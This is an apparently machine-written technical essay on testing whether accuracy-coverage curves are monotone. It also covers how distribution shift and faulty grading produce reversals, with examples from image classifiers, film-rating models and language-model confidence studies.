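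The simulation follows the usual method for testing an ordering. *Isotonic regression for metallic microstructure data* (2020) applies this method to continuous measurements by fitting the data, generating new samples under the hypothesis being tested, and recalculating the test statistic for each sample. It generates the samples by resampling the residuals around each group's mean, but right-or-wrong answers have to be simulated with Bernoulli draws.

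The largest-rise simulation accounts for searching along the curve, because it searches each simulated curve in the same way as the real one. It doesn't account for searching across models. If the test's false-alarm rate were exactly 5%, we would expect one of 20 models with no true reversals to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

*SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, applies the Bonferroni correction when choosing among $K$ thresholds. To keep the overall chance of a mistaken bound below $\delta$, it computes each bound so that its chance of being wrong is at most $\delta/K$. For 50 accepted answers with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is 5.8% if one threshold is fixed in advance and 11.3% if the threshold is chosen from 20 candidates.

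Comparing two confidence scores on the same test needs another adjustment, because their results are not independent. Chemists face the same problem when they rank compounds by predicted activity and plot the share of active compounds found against the share tested. *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves* warns against treating two such results as independent proportions. Competing scores tend to rank the same items highly, so their errors are correlated, and the difference between them may be less uncertain than a calculation assuming independence would suggest. A bootstrap should therefore evaluate both scores on the same resampled items.

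### Which kind of monotonicity to test

The pool-adjacent-violators fit assumes that marginal accuracy never rises, which is a stricter condition than a monotone curve requires. Rejecting this assumption shows misranking, but not necessarily a reversal in the curve.

Statisticians studied the weaker condition decades before anyone applied it to language models. *Estimation of Starshaped Sequences of Poisson and Normal Means* (Shaked, 1979) found the best-fitting sequence of means under a condition of this type. *Dual Convex Cones of Order Restrictions with Applications* (Dykstra, 1984) calls a sequence "decreasing on the average" if its weighted running averages never rise. If the sequence is the accuracy of each band and the weights are the band sizes, this condition is equivalent to the accuracy-coverage curve being monotone.

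*Order Restricted Statistical Tests on Multinomial and Poisson Parameters* (Dykstra and Robertson, 1982) develops a likelihood ratio test with this condition as the null hypothesis. The test compares how well the data fit with and without the condition. The paper derives the test's large-sample distribution for Poisson counts, among others. When errors are rare, the number in each band is close to a Poisson count, so the test suits accurate models. For errors the direction is reversed, and the null hypothesis is that the running error rate never falls.

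Simulated p-values from the pool-adjacent-violators fit are approximate. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, cite theoretical work showing that resampling can give wrong answers about the fitted curve itself, even with unlimited data. That result doesn't directly concern the largest rise, but it is a good reason not to rely heavily on a p-value of 0.04.

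### Testing every interval at once

Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues developed a test that doesn't require simulation or choosing bands. They designed it for predicted probabilities, but it works for any confidence score if the outcome is whether the answer was right.

The test computes upper and lower bounds on the average accuracy of every block of consecutive answers in the ranking. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, the least confident answer in a block is no more likely to be right than the block's average answer. The block's upper bound therefore applies to that answer and to every answer below it. Similarly, the lower bound applies to the block's most confident answer and to every answer above it. The test rejects monotonicity if any answer's lower bound exceeds its upper bound.

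The bounds are Clopper-Pearson limits with a Bonferroni correction, so the guarantee holds at any sample size. With 1,000 different scores, though, there are 500,500 blocks, so each bound may fail with probability of only 0.00000005. Dimitriadis and colleagues measured how much this strictness weakens the test's ability to detect inversions, using simulations where accuracy fell over a middle stretch of the confidence scale before rising again. The stretch covered between 31% and 41% of the items. The table shows how often the test detected the inversion.

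| Depth of the inversion | 1,024 items | 4,096 items | 8,192 items | 32,768 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 points | 14% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 21 points | 1% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 points | 0% | 8% | 71% | 100% |
| 8 points | 0% | 0% | 1% | 89% |
| No inversion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A benchmark of 1,000 questions would usually miss even a 27-point inversion of this kind. The simulations are a hard case because accuracy in the affected stretch was near 50%, where random variation is greatest. The bounds are much narrower near 0% or 100%. Even so, a failure to reject is weak evidence against an inversion unless the test set is very large. Grouping nearby scores helps because it reduces the number of blocks.

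With enough data, the test can detect real inversions. Dimitriadis and colleagues applied it to three models that predicted low birth weight, using a million held-out births. It rejected monotonicity for one of them, at predicted probabilities between 0.1% and 2.7%. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) extends the method to a wider family of outcomes, including counts, and likewise links crossed bounds to a faulty ranking.

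Other tests look for local departures from monotonicity instead of bounding every answer. *Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (Akakpo, Balabdaoui and Durot, 2014) uses a cumulative graph like $H(c)$, the share of all items answered correctly so far, which is concave when marginal accuracy never rises. The test measures how far the graph lies below the lowest concave curve that covers it, on many intervals of different lengths. *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (Chetverikov, 2012) gives a general framework for such tests and sets their cut-offs by bootstrap. The test by Akakpo and colleagues assumes a signal with continuous noise, so it would need to be adapted for right-or-wrong answers.

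### How much data would settle the example

Suppose the true accuracies in the example are 84% and 94%. With four times the original data, or 200 answers in the top band and 600 in the next, the comparison in step 2 would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference, even after a correction for ten comparisons. If the observed accuracies were again 84% and 94%, $z$ would be 4.4. If the first 50 answers were the top 5% of a 1,000-item test, the new test would need 4,000 items.

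A reversal noticed because it is large will probably be smaller in new data. If the top band's true accuracy were 89% instead of 84%, the same test would need about 650 answers in that band and 2,000 in the next.

Testing new items is more efficient than running a larger search through old ones. After the first test identifies two candidate bands, a second test can examine only those bands, so it needs no correction for searching. For the 10-point difference, about 130 and 390 new answers in the two bands would give the same 90% chance of detection.

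More data won't help if the labels are wrong, so someone should also read the eight errors in the top band. If three of them were labelling mistakes, the comparison would be 45 out of 50 against 141 out of 150, and $z$ would fall from 2.2 to just under 1. To keep the check fair, the reader should also go through the nine errors in the second band and a sample of the answers marked right, preferably without knowing which band each item came from.

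## Why distribution shift bends the curve

If a reversal is too large to be chance and does not come from bad labels, the confidence score ranks some items wrongly. A common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or tune a model and the data the model now processes. Shift usually lowers the accuracy-coverage curve. Whether it also causes a reversal depends on where the score ranks the affected items.

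### Covariate shift, unseen classes and drift

Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the possible answers stay the same. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned from photographs of cats and has to recognise paintings of cats.

An input belongs to an unseen class when its correct label is not one the model can output. A classifier that has only animal labels will be wrong about every picture of a tram. Heng and Soh call this semantic shift, while *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* calls it label shift, a term statisticians usually reserve for a change in how common each class is.

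Drift over time changes the right answers themselves. Doku describes it with the formula

$$Y_{x,t}=f(x)+g(x,t)+\varepsilon$$

If $Y$ is the rating someone gives a film, then $f$ is their stable taste, $g$ is the part of the rating that depends on the time or their circumstances, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. More data about the past improves the estimate of $f$ but may do little to improve the estimate of $g$.

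In the textbook case, covariate shift changes how often each kind of input appears but not the chance that the model answers a given input correctly. A score that ranks every possible input correctly therefore still gives a monotone curve. A monotone curve on the old data does not guarantee one on the new data, because the running average can hide inversions. In an earlier example, three equal bands had accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, from most to least confident, and the curve was monotone. Suppose the new data contain fewer easy items, so that the bands make up 10%, 45% and 45%. Selective accuracy is then 0.90 after the first band, 0.655 after the second and 0.675 after the third, so the curve has a reversal even though no band's accuracy has changed.

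Unseen classes and drift can make even a confidence ranking that was correct for every familiar input unreliable. Unseen classes add items that the model always gets wrong, and drift changes which answers are right.

### When shifted items crowd the top ranks

Suppose a model is tested on 900 familiar items and 100 shifted ones. It correctly answers 90% of the familiar items and half of the shifted ones, but it assigns high confidence to many of the shifted items.

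| Threshold | Familiar items answered | Shifted items answered | Right answers | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 300 (97% right) | 60 (50% right) | 321 | 0.36 | 89.2% |
| Looser | 600 (95% right) | 70 (50% right) | 605 | 0.67 | 90.3% |
| None | 900 (90% right) | 100 (50% right) | 860 | 1.00 | 86.0% |

The curve is monotone for the familiar items alone, falling from 97% to 95% to 90%, and flat for the shifted items. Combining the two groups produces a reversal because 60% of the shifted items pass the strictest threshold, compared with only a third of the familiar ones.

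If $s$ is the share of answered items that are shifted, and $A_F$ and $A_S$ are the accuracies on answered familiar and shifted items, then

$$A=(1-s)A_F+sA_S$$

Between the first two thresholds, $s$ falls from 16.7% to 10.4%, which raises selective accuracy by about 2.9 points. Accuracy on familiar inputs falls from 97% to 95%, which lowers selective accuracy by about 1.7 points, so selective accuracy rises by a net 1.1 points.

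Low accuracy on the shifted items is not enough to make the curve non-monotone. If the strictest threshold had accepted a third of the shifted items and the looser one two thirds, selective accuracy would have fallen from 92.3% to 90.5% to 86.0% as coverage increased. The curve would have been lower than before the shift but still monotone.

The proportion of shifted items also matters. The next table keeps the original acceptance rates and varies only that proportion.

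| Shifted items, share of all items | Accuracy at the strictest threshold | At the looser threshold | With no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 92.9% | 92.6% | 88.0% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 86.0% |
| 50% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The reversal appears once shifted items make up about 6% of the total. When half the items are shifted, the strictest threshold gives lower accuracy than answering everything. When every item is shifted, the curve is flat.

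In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early experiment with this kind of mixture. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which included news and trivia questions. At a softmax confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on the others, so the same confidence threshold corresponded to a different accuracy for each group.

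They also trained a second model, a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Its inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer and BERT's five highest softmax probabilities. Half of its training questions came from SQuAD and half from an unfamiliar dataset not used in the test. The table gives the share of questions each method could answer at two levels of accuracy.

| Ranking | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
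|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 21.1% | 48.2% |
| Calibrator | 29.4% | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 66.6% | 74.9% |

The calibrator had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source, but it helped when the sources were mixed, as the worked example would suggest.

The curve was lower, with no sign of a reversal. With softmax confidence, it runs from 90% accuracy at a coverage of 0.21 to 80% at 0.48 and about 60% at full coverage, where BERT answers every question. These points are averages over many pairs of datasets, so they could hide a reversal in one pair or at very low coverage. Kamath and colleagues found that softmax confidence was lower on average for the unfamiliar questions, which may have kept most of them out of the top ranks.

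### Two moons and tissue slides

Rabanser and Papernot applied shifts of controlled size. Their simplest dataset, two moons, consists of two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. They left the training points unchanged and either sheared the test points sideways, rotated them by 30 degrees, or moved them one unit to the right and half a unit down.

The last of these changes shows how covariate shift can create confident errors. In the standard layout, the right-hand tip of the upper crescent is at (1, 0). The shift moves it to (2, −0.5), which is much closer to the lower crescent than to any training point from the upper one. A classifier is likely to mislabel that point, and may do so with high confidence.

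Rabanser and Papernot also tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10C, which adds blur, noise, fog and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 photographs, and on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect cancer in tissue slides. The Camelyon17 test slides came from a different hospital system than the training slides. In all these experiments, shift moved the curve further below the ceiling set by a perfect ranking, and stronger shifts generally moved it further. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstaining no longer isolates the easy inputs. They report wider gaps but no reversals, so their results are evidence that shift weakens the ranking, but not that it makes the curve change direction.

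Their theory treats shift as an additional term in the selective classification gap. They bound this term by the largest difference, over a chosen set of functions, between a function's average on the training data and its average on the test data. This bound is the same at every coverage, which cannot be right in general. Suppose examples that the model gets wrong with its highest confidence replace 5% of the data. The average of any function with values between 0 and 1 changes by at most 0.05, but accuracy at 5% coverage could fall from 100% to zero. A valid bound has to grow as coverage $c$ shrinks, roughly in proportion to $1/c$. A small shift can therefore greatly reduce accuracy at the left end of the curve, where coverage is low, while barely changing accuracy at full coverage.

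### Unseen classes and the scale of softmax scores

The clearest reversal under shift comes from *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*. The paper compares the highest softmax probability with a simpler score, the confidence margin, which is the highest raw output minus the second highest. Unlike the signed margin used earlier, the confidence margin does not depend on whether the answer is right. A second version, the geometric margin, first divides each raw output by the length of that class's weight vector, so that it measures distance from a boundary.

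The argument for both margins is that rescaling a network's raw outputs, as temperature scaling does, can change how inputs rank by softmax score but never how they rank by margin.

A toy problem in the paper shows how softmax scores can rank points in the wrong order. Four clusters of points, one per class, are centred on the diagonals of a square, and the best classifier assigns each point to the quadrant it is in. With the paper's settings, this classifier has an 89% chance of being right about a point at (0.3, 0.3) and a 50% chance at (2, 0), which is exactly on the boundary between two quadrants. But at the original scale, the softmax score is 0.37 for the first point and 0.47 for the second, so the point with the 50% chance ranks higher. Multiplying the raw outputs by four corrects the order, with scores of 0.71 and 0.50. The lead ranks the two points correctly at any scale.

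This matters under shift because a small change in the inputs can push points near a boundary onto the wrong side. At 80% coverage, selecting by the lead keeps only points some distance from the nearest boundary, while selecting by softmax keeps points right beside one. The lead still did better than softmax after the experimenters moved each point at random by up to 0.5 in each direction. With shifts of up to 2, the classes were so mixed that the lead no longer did better at high coverage.

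The main experiment used EVA, a classifier that gets 88.8% of ImageNet photographs right. One test also included corrupted versions of the photographs, and another included 17,256 pictures from unseen classes. The table gives selective risk averaged over the first 10% of coverage, the first 50% and the whole range.

| Test images | Softmax: first 10% | First 50% | All | Lead: first 10% | First 50% | All |
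|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 3.20% | 2.36% | 3.38% | 0.16% | 0.53% | 2.39% |
| Familiar and corrupted | 4.52% | 3.66% | 5.93% | 0.24% | 0.96% | 4.77% |
| Familiar and unseen classes | 13.1% | 7.52% | 12.6% | 1.04% | 3.34% | 11.7% |

These averages prove that the softmax curve has a reversal. If risk never fell as coverage rose, its average over the first 10% could not be higher than its average over the first 50%. With unseen classes, the first average is 5.6 points higher, which is roughly calculated to be more than nine standard errors. The paper reports that risk near zero coverage climbs almost to its full-coverage level, which is about 34% when calculated from the numbers of images.

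This reversal was present without shift, but shift made it much larger. On familiar images alone, the softmax average for the first 10% was 0.8 points higher than for the first 50%, a difference of about two standard errors. Corrupted images raised the risk everywhere but left that difference at about 0.9 points, while unseen classes widened it greatly.

The lead shows no reversal in these averages, and it was already far better on familiar images. According to the paper, it works with unseen classes because no class should be a clear winner when the right one is missing. These results don't establish that a good score must preserve the size of the raw outputs. The highest raw output preserves it, but its average risk over the first 10% with unseen classes was 21.1%, worse than softmax.

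The advantage of the lead also depends on the task. The paper tested two other models under covariate shift, one that identifies animals in photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam) and one that predicts ratings from Amazon reviews by new users. Softmax and the lead performed about equally well on both. Shift raised softmax's average risk over all coverages from 12.3% to 14.0% on Amazon, but only from 10.0% to 10.1% on iWildCam. On both tasks, average risk was lowest over the first 10% of coverage, so these averages show no sign of a reversal.

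### Ranking by a likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best way to decide between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that an answer is right and that it is wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of input $x$ among items the model gets right and $p_w(x)$ its density among items it gets wrong. If $p(x)$ is the chance of being right on $x$ and $a$ is full-coverage accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

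$$\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The last factor is the same for every item, so ranking by the ratio $p_c/p_w$ gives the same order as ranking by the true chance of being right. Franc and colleagues proved that no other ranking gives lower risk at any coverage.

The result holds under any kind of shift, as long as both densities describe the shifted data. In practice, Heng and Soh estimate these densities from training items. One of their scores compares an item's distance from training items the model got right with its distance from those it got wrong. After a shift, those distances may no longer reflect the model's chance of being right, so the proof does not guarantee a monotone curve.

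The scores still worked well in tests that mixed familiar and shifted data. The table gives the AURC, which is the average selective risk over all coverages, as a percentage. "Best new score" is the best combination of a distance score with either softmax or the lead.

| Model and test data | Softmax | Lead over the runner-up | Best new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet and six shifted versions | 8.43% | 5.67% | 5.01% |
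| EVA, ImageNet and three shifted versions | 5.43% | 4.11% | 3.86% |
| DistilBERT, Amazon reviews with new users | 13.9% | 14.1% | 13.6% |

Most of the improvement on images came from replacing softmax with the lead. On Amazon reviews, the differences were small. Heng and Soh report that their image curves remain "stable even at low coverage". The averages are consistent with this but cannot confirm it, because a curve with a low AURC can still have a reversal.

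Heng and Soh rescale the AURC, which is the average selective risk across coverage levels, so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random ranking has an expected score of 1. A score above 1 means that average selective risk is higher than the risk of answering everything. Accuracy must then be below its full-coverage value at some lower coverage, so the accuracy-coverage curve must rise somewhere between that point and full coverage.

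This happened when the energy score, a smoothed version of the highest raw output, was used to rank CLIP's answers. It scored 0.90 on ImageNet alone, slightly better than random. Covariate shift raised this to 1.59, much worse than random, when the test set also included corrupted images. Average selective risk on that larger set was 49%, while the published figures imply an error rate of about 33% at full coverage. Softmax improved under the same shift, from 0.54 to 0.33.

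### Film ratings that go out of date

In Doku's tests on MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings, a model predicts how many stars a user will give a film. Its confidence score measures how much data it has, which is the wrong thing to measure. The score is the number of earlier ratings by the user or for the film, whichever is smaller. For new users, Doku used the film's count, and for new films, the user's count.

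Doku measured root mean squared error, in stars, while declining up to 25% of predictions, starting with the least confident. With new users, error fell at every step, from 1.057 to 1.012. When the model was trained on earlier ratings and tested on later ones, error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 after the first 10% of predictions were declined, then rose to 1.035 as more were declined.

Doku also tried other scores on the later ratings. One was the disagreement among five models trained from different random starting points. Another used recency, including the time since the user or film last had a rating. The last two columns of the table show how inaccurate the declined predictions were. They follow from the published errors after squaring each one and weighting it by the share of predictions it covers. For the first 10% declined with new users, for example, the error is

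$$\sqrt{\frac{1.057^2-0.9\times 1.027^2}{0.1}}\approx 1.30$$

| Test set | Confidence score | Error with none declined | 10% declined | 25% declined | Error in the first 10% declined | Error in the next 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | Count | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| New films | Count | 1.068 | 1.063 | 1.062 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Later ratings | Count | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 | 1.08 | 0.95 |
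| Later ratings | Recency | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Later ratings | Disagreement | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| Later ratings | Random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

For new users, the predictions with the least data were the worst, so declining them helped. For later ratings, this was true only of the first 10% declined. The next 15% had an error of 0.95, compared with 1.035 for the predictions the system kept, so it was declining some of its better predictions.

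Doku finds that error rises at three of five steps for the count score, the same as for random declining, and concludes that counts are uninformative about drift. But the number of rises is weak evidence without error bars, since random declining moves the error up and down by chance. Under random declining, the error was 1.027, 1.028, 1.026, 1.024, 1.025 and 1.028, a range of 0.004 with no clear direction. The count score's three rises were consecutive and totaled 0.014.

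The size of the change is more informative. If errors were independent and roughly normal, the gap between 0.95 and 1.035 would be about six standard errors on the 20,000 test ratings. Ratings by the same person are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger, but the reversal is probably real. Over that range, declining by count was worse than declining at random. The single wrong-way step for disagreement was a rise of 0.001, which is too small to mean much.

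Whether drift caused the reversal is less certain. Doku suggests that a long history can be misleading because it describes tastes that have since changed. The recency score removed most of the climb, which supports this explanation, but adding counts to recency in one model raised error to 1.043. Doku also reports no test on a random split of the ratings, which would have shown whether counts ranked the errors correctly without drift. The tests decline at most 25% of predictions, down to a coverage of 0.75, so they cannot show what happens among the most confident predictions.

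The correlation between count and accuracy did not predict whether error would rise as the system declined more cases. It was 0.043 for later ratings and only 0.015 for new films, even though error on new films hardly ever rose.

### Using a reversal as an alarm

In many systems, the correct labels arrive days or months after the predictions. An operator could redraw the curve with each new batch of labels and treat a new reversal as a sign of shift.

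Such an alarm needs a curve from before the shift for comparison, because a reversal can have other causes. EVA's softmax curve reversed on familiar images. Doku found another reversal in advertising data from Criteo, using a confidence score with hand-set weights. The low-confidence group had a 9.31% rate of conversions (clicks that led to a sale or similar result), and the medium group had 6.92%. Fitting the weights to the data, using the same features, put the groups in the right order.

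A reversal is also slow to detect. In the mixture of 900 familiar and 100 shifted items, the first 360 answers are 89.2% accurate and the next 310 are 91.6% accurate, a difference of only about one standard error. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 5,000 labelled answers from the two bands to have a 90% chance of detecting it. The same shift lowers accuracy at the strictest threshold from 97% to 89.2%. If the operator knows the original figure well, about 75 labelled answers are enough to detect that drop with the same reliability. The operator can therefore detect the shift much sooner from the drop in accuracy, while the reversal adds information about where in the ranking the errors are.

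To draw the whole curve, an operator needs labels for the cases the system declines, and some of these may never arrive. A doctor who reads every declined scan eventually supplies them. But if a recommender shows only its confident suggestions, nobody learns how users would have reacted to the others. The operator can then draw the curve only up to the current coverage and will miss a reversal that begins beyond it.

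The shift may also change again before the labels come in. Doku divided the later MovieLens ratings into four consecutive blocks of 5,000 and declined the 15% with the lowest counts in each.

| Block | Error with none declined | Error with 15% declined | Effect of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.030 | 1.027 | Helped |
| 2 | 1.015 | 1.026 | Hurt |
| 3 | 1.016 | 1.020 | Hurt |
| 4 | 1.047 | 1.040 | Helped |

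An operator who used each block to decide whether to decline predictions in the next would have been right for block 3 and wrong for blocks 2 and 4. Only block 2's change is more than two standard errors, and the others are small enough to be chance. Blocks of 5,000 were therefore too small to reliably detect an effect of this size, even with every label available.

Doku also tried using each block to re-estimate how accurate each confidence level was, merging any levels that were in the wrong order. The paper reports that this made average error slightly worse, at 1.032 compared with 1.028. The whole difference comes from block 1, which had no earlier block to learn from. The two methods had almost identical errors in the other three blocks, so re-estimation showed no benefit and no real harm in this experiment.

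Rabanser and Papernot recommend statistical tests that compare new inputs with the training inputs. The tests need no labels, so they can give a warning before anyone knows which predictions were correct. But the changes they detect in the data may not affect the ranking. For example, the new camera locations in iWildCam hardly changed the softmax scores' average risk.

When labels arrive, someone still needs to read the confident errors, because new data can also bring new grading problems. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident errors on trivia questions unlike those used to train either BERT or the calibrator. In 62, BERT had given a valid alternative answer or selected slightly different text from the official answer.

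## What the curves of language models have shown

Faulty grading also produced the most extreme curve yet reported for a language model. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell sharply as coverage shrank, which suggested that its most confident answers were its least accurate. The author, Jon-Paul Cacioli, has since withdrawn that result. A revised companion paper, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), attributes it to a scoring error, so DeepSeek-R1 is no longer an example of an accurate model with a reversed curve.

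In most other curves from 2026, accuracy falls as coverage grows, with small irregularities. The clearest remaining reversal comes from a mismatch between the question a model answered and the label used to grade it.

### Twenty models and a four-level score

Cacioli gave 20 models 524 questions in six tracks, including learning, attention and social cognition. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Keeping and betting scored 3, keeping without betting 2, withdrawing but betting 1, and withdrawing without betting 0.

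The table gives selective accuracy for seven of the models, as first reported.

| Model | Full coverage | 80% | 70% | 50% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 0.717 |
| Qwen 235B | 90.3% | 93.8% | 94.3% | 93.2% | 0.648 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0% | 95.4% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.539 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 94.3% | 0.522 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 92.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 0.518 |
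| Gemma 3 1B | 60.3% | 60.0% | 59.4% | 72.9% | 0.483 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (withdrawn) | 85.3% | 81.7% | 79.3% | 71.0% | 0.031 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's curve has the expected shape. The study classified the scores of 14 models as valid and describes their accuracy as rising monotonically as coverage shrinks. But for six of them, accuracy falls slightly as coverage shrinks from 80% to 50%. The largest drop, 1.1 points for Qwen 235B, is small enough to be chance.

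These figures all predate the correction, which affected more than DeepSeek-R1. The first version implies 30 errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39 for Qwen 80B Think, but the corrected analysis counts 24 and 27, so the other curves may also change. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), another corrected companion paper, reports that every dramatic result in its first version came from values "the pipeline had supplied" and not from the models. Two reviews by Anthropic's Claude found the errors.

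The study is also limited because it has one author and uses one set of questions. Its 20 models come from only seven families, so they are not 20 independent tests.

### Rebuilding the DeepSeek-R1 curve

The withdrawn figures still illustrate how a few large groups of tied answers can determine a whole curve. DeepSeek-R1 kept 95 of its 524 answers (18.1%), and 24 of those (25.3%) were marked right. It withdrew the other 429, of which 423 (98.6%) were marked right.

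A coverage of 30% requires 158 answers, which means all 95 kept answers and 63 withdrawn ones. If those 63 were all right, selective accuracy is

$$\frac{24+63}{95+63}=\frac{87}{158}=55.1\%$$

which is the published figure. The keep-or-withdraw choice does not determine which 63 withdrawn answers to include. Since only six of the 429 were wrong, a different selection could lower the result to 51.3% at most.

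At 10% coverage, the choice matters much more. All 53 answers there come from the 95 kept ones, and between 0 and 24 of them could be right, so accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 45%. The published 11.3% corresponds to six right answers. The betting question divides the groups further, so the true ranges may be narrower. The keep-or-withdraw decision alone fixes only one point below full coverage, 25.3% accuracy at 18.1% coverage.

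A steep reversal over the whole range, like this one, would indicate that confidence is strongly related to correctness but with the wrong sign. An unrelated score would give a roughly flat curve. Reversing the order of a score changes its AUROC from $A$ to $1-A$, so DeepSeek-R1's 0.031 would become 0.969, far above the study's best result of 0.717. That is unusual enough to justify checking the grading before concluding anything about the model.

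Judging by the published totals, the error appears to have been in the track called prospective regulation, which has 72 questions. DeepSeek-R1's AUROC on that track was exactly 0.000, so every answer marked wrong ranked above every answer marked right. In total, DeepSeek-R1 had 77 answers marked wrong, of which it kept 71 and withdrew six. If all 71 kept errors came from prospective regulation, removing that track would leave six errors. The corrected analysis uses five tracks and reports six errors for DeepSeek-R1.

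On this reconstruction, DeepSeek-R1 answered about 99% of the remaining questions correctly. It kept 24 answers, all of them correct, and withdrew about 428, of which 98.6% were correct, so its curve would be almost flat. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* concludes that the model's six errors are too few to tell whether its withdrawals track correctness.

### Did DeepSeek-R1 misread the question?

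The one oddity left after the correction is that DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers. Its "withdraw" choices may not have signaled doubt. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) reported, before the correction, that DeepSeek-R1 both withdrew its answer and bet on it for 37% of the questions it answered correctly. Those choices contradict each other if both express confidence.

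Cacioli attributed this over-withdrawal to training in step-by-step reasoning. A misreading of the format would explain it equally well. Asking the same questions in different words could help distinguish between them.

DeepSeek-R1 used another format on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, where it stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Its AUROC was 0.769, so its confidence is not generally useless or backwards. The questions also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording.

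### Flat curves from blanket confidence

Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, kept 96.6% of its answers. In the first analysis, those answers were 94.3% accurate and the 18 it withdrew were 94.4% accurate, so withdrawing them made no difference to accuracy. Even if all 18 had been wrong, withdrawing them would have raised accuracy only from 94.3% to 97.6%. A keep-or-withdraw question can trace only a small part of the accuracy-coverage curve when a model gives the same reply for nearly every answer.

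The corrected analysis no longer classifies Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence as invalid, because 24 errors are too few to establish blanket confidence. Like DeepSeek-R1, Gemini ranked its answers well on MMLU when it stated its confidence as a number, with an AUROC of 0.765. Qwen 80B Think, which withdrew only five answers in the first analysis, reached 0.745.

*Screen Before You Interpret* found that most models gave nearly all their answers a stated confidence above the midpoint of the scale, so dividing answers at the midpoint separates very little. The exact confidence numbers often still rank the answers usefully. A flat curve from a two-way question may therefore reflect the coarseness of the question.

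The paper describes Qwen 80B Think's curve as flat, but the model's accuracy rises by 3.6 points at 50% coverage, more than Claude Opus 4.6's 3.2. Gemma 3 1B gains 12.6 points at 50% coverage, although its AUROC is slightly below chance. It also gains accuracy at 10% coverage, but that gain may be due to tied scores.

Gemma's gain at 50% coverage is too large to come from picking half the answers at random, since the accuracy of a random half would be within about 4 points of its overall accuracy 95% of the time. Its curve is also odd because the published figures imply that the answers added between 50% and 70% coverage were only about 26% accurate, while those added after 70% were about 62% accurate. Ties could explain this too, if the file had a block of hard questions in the middle. An easy first half of the file could also have inflated the gains of other models, including those whose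 curves look normal.

### Jev's falling curves

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, chooses among given options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. These probabilities provide a much finer score than a keep-or-withdraw question. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that accuracy rises steadily as Jev withholds its least confident answers. The table gives four examples.

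| Task | Full coverage | 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Banking77: the purpose of a bank customer's message | 79.7% | 96.3% |
| SIB-200: the topic of a sentence, in many languages | 81.5% | 98.2% |
| ANLI: whether one statement follows from another | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Emotion: the emotion in a short message | 58.5% | 73.3% |

Jev was poorly calibrated on Emotion, with an expected calibration error of 0.279, but declining to answer half the questions still raised its accuracy by almost 15 points. An open-weight Qwen model did about as well as Jev at 50% coverage, scoring 94.5% on Banking77 and 88.0% on ANLI. On medical benchmarks, *MedJev* found that the model it tested was more accurate than Qwen3.5-9B at most coverages.

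*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used Jev to detect ten kinds of misbehaviour by other language models, such as deception and following harmful requests. The paper asked each question in three forms. The table shows accuracy on Jev's most confident decisions, pooled over roughly 10,000 decisions for each form.

| Form of the question | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 50% | All | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
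| Yes or no | 99.4% | 98.0% | 93.1% | 80.6% | 0.780 |
| Three-level rating | 98.8% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.762 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 94.4% | 96.5% | 92.4% | 81.4% | 0.745 |

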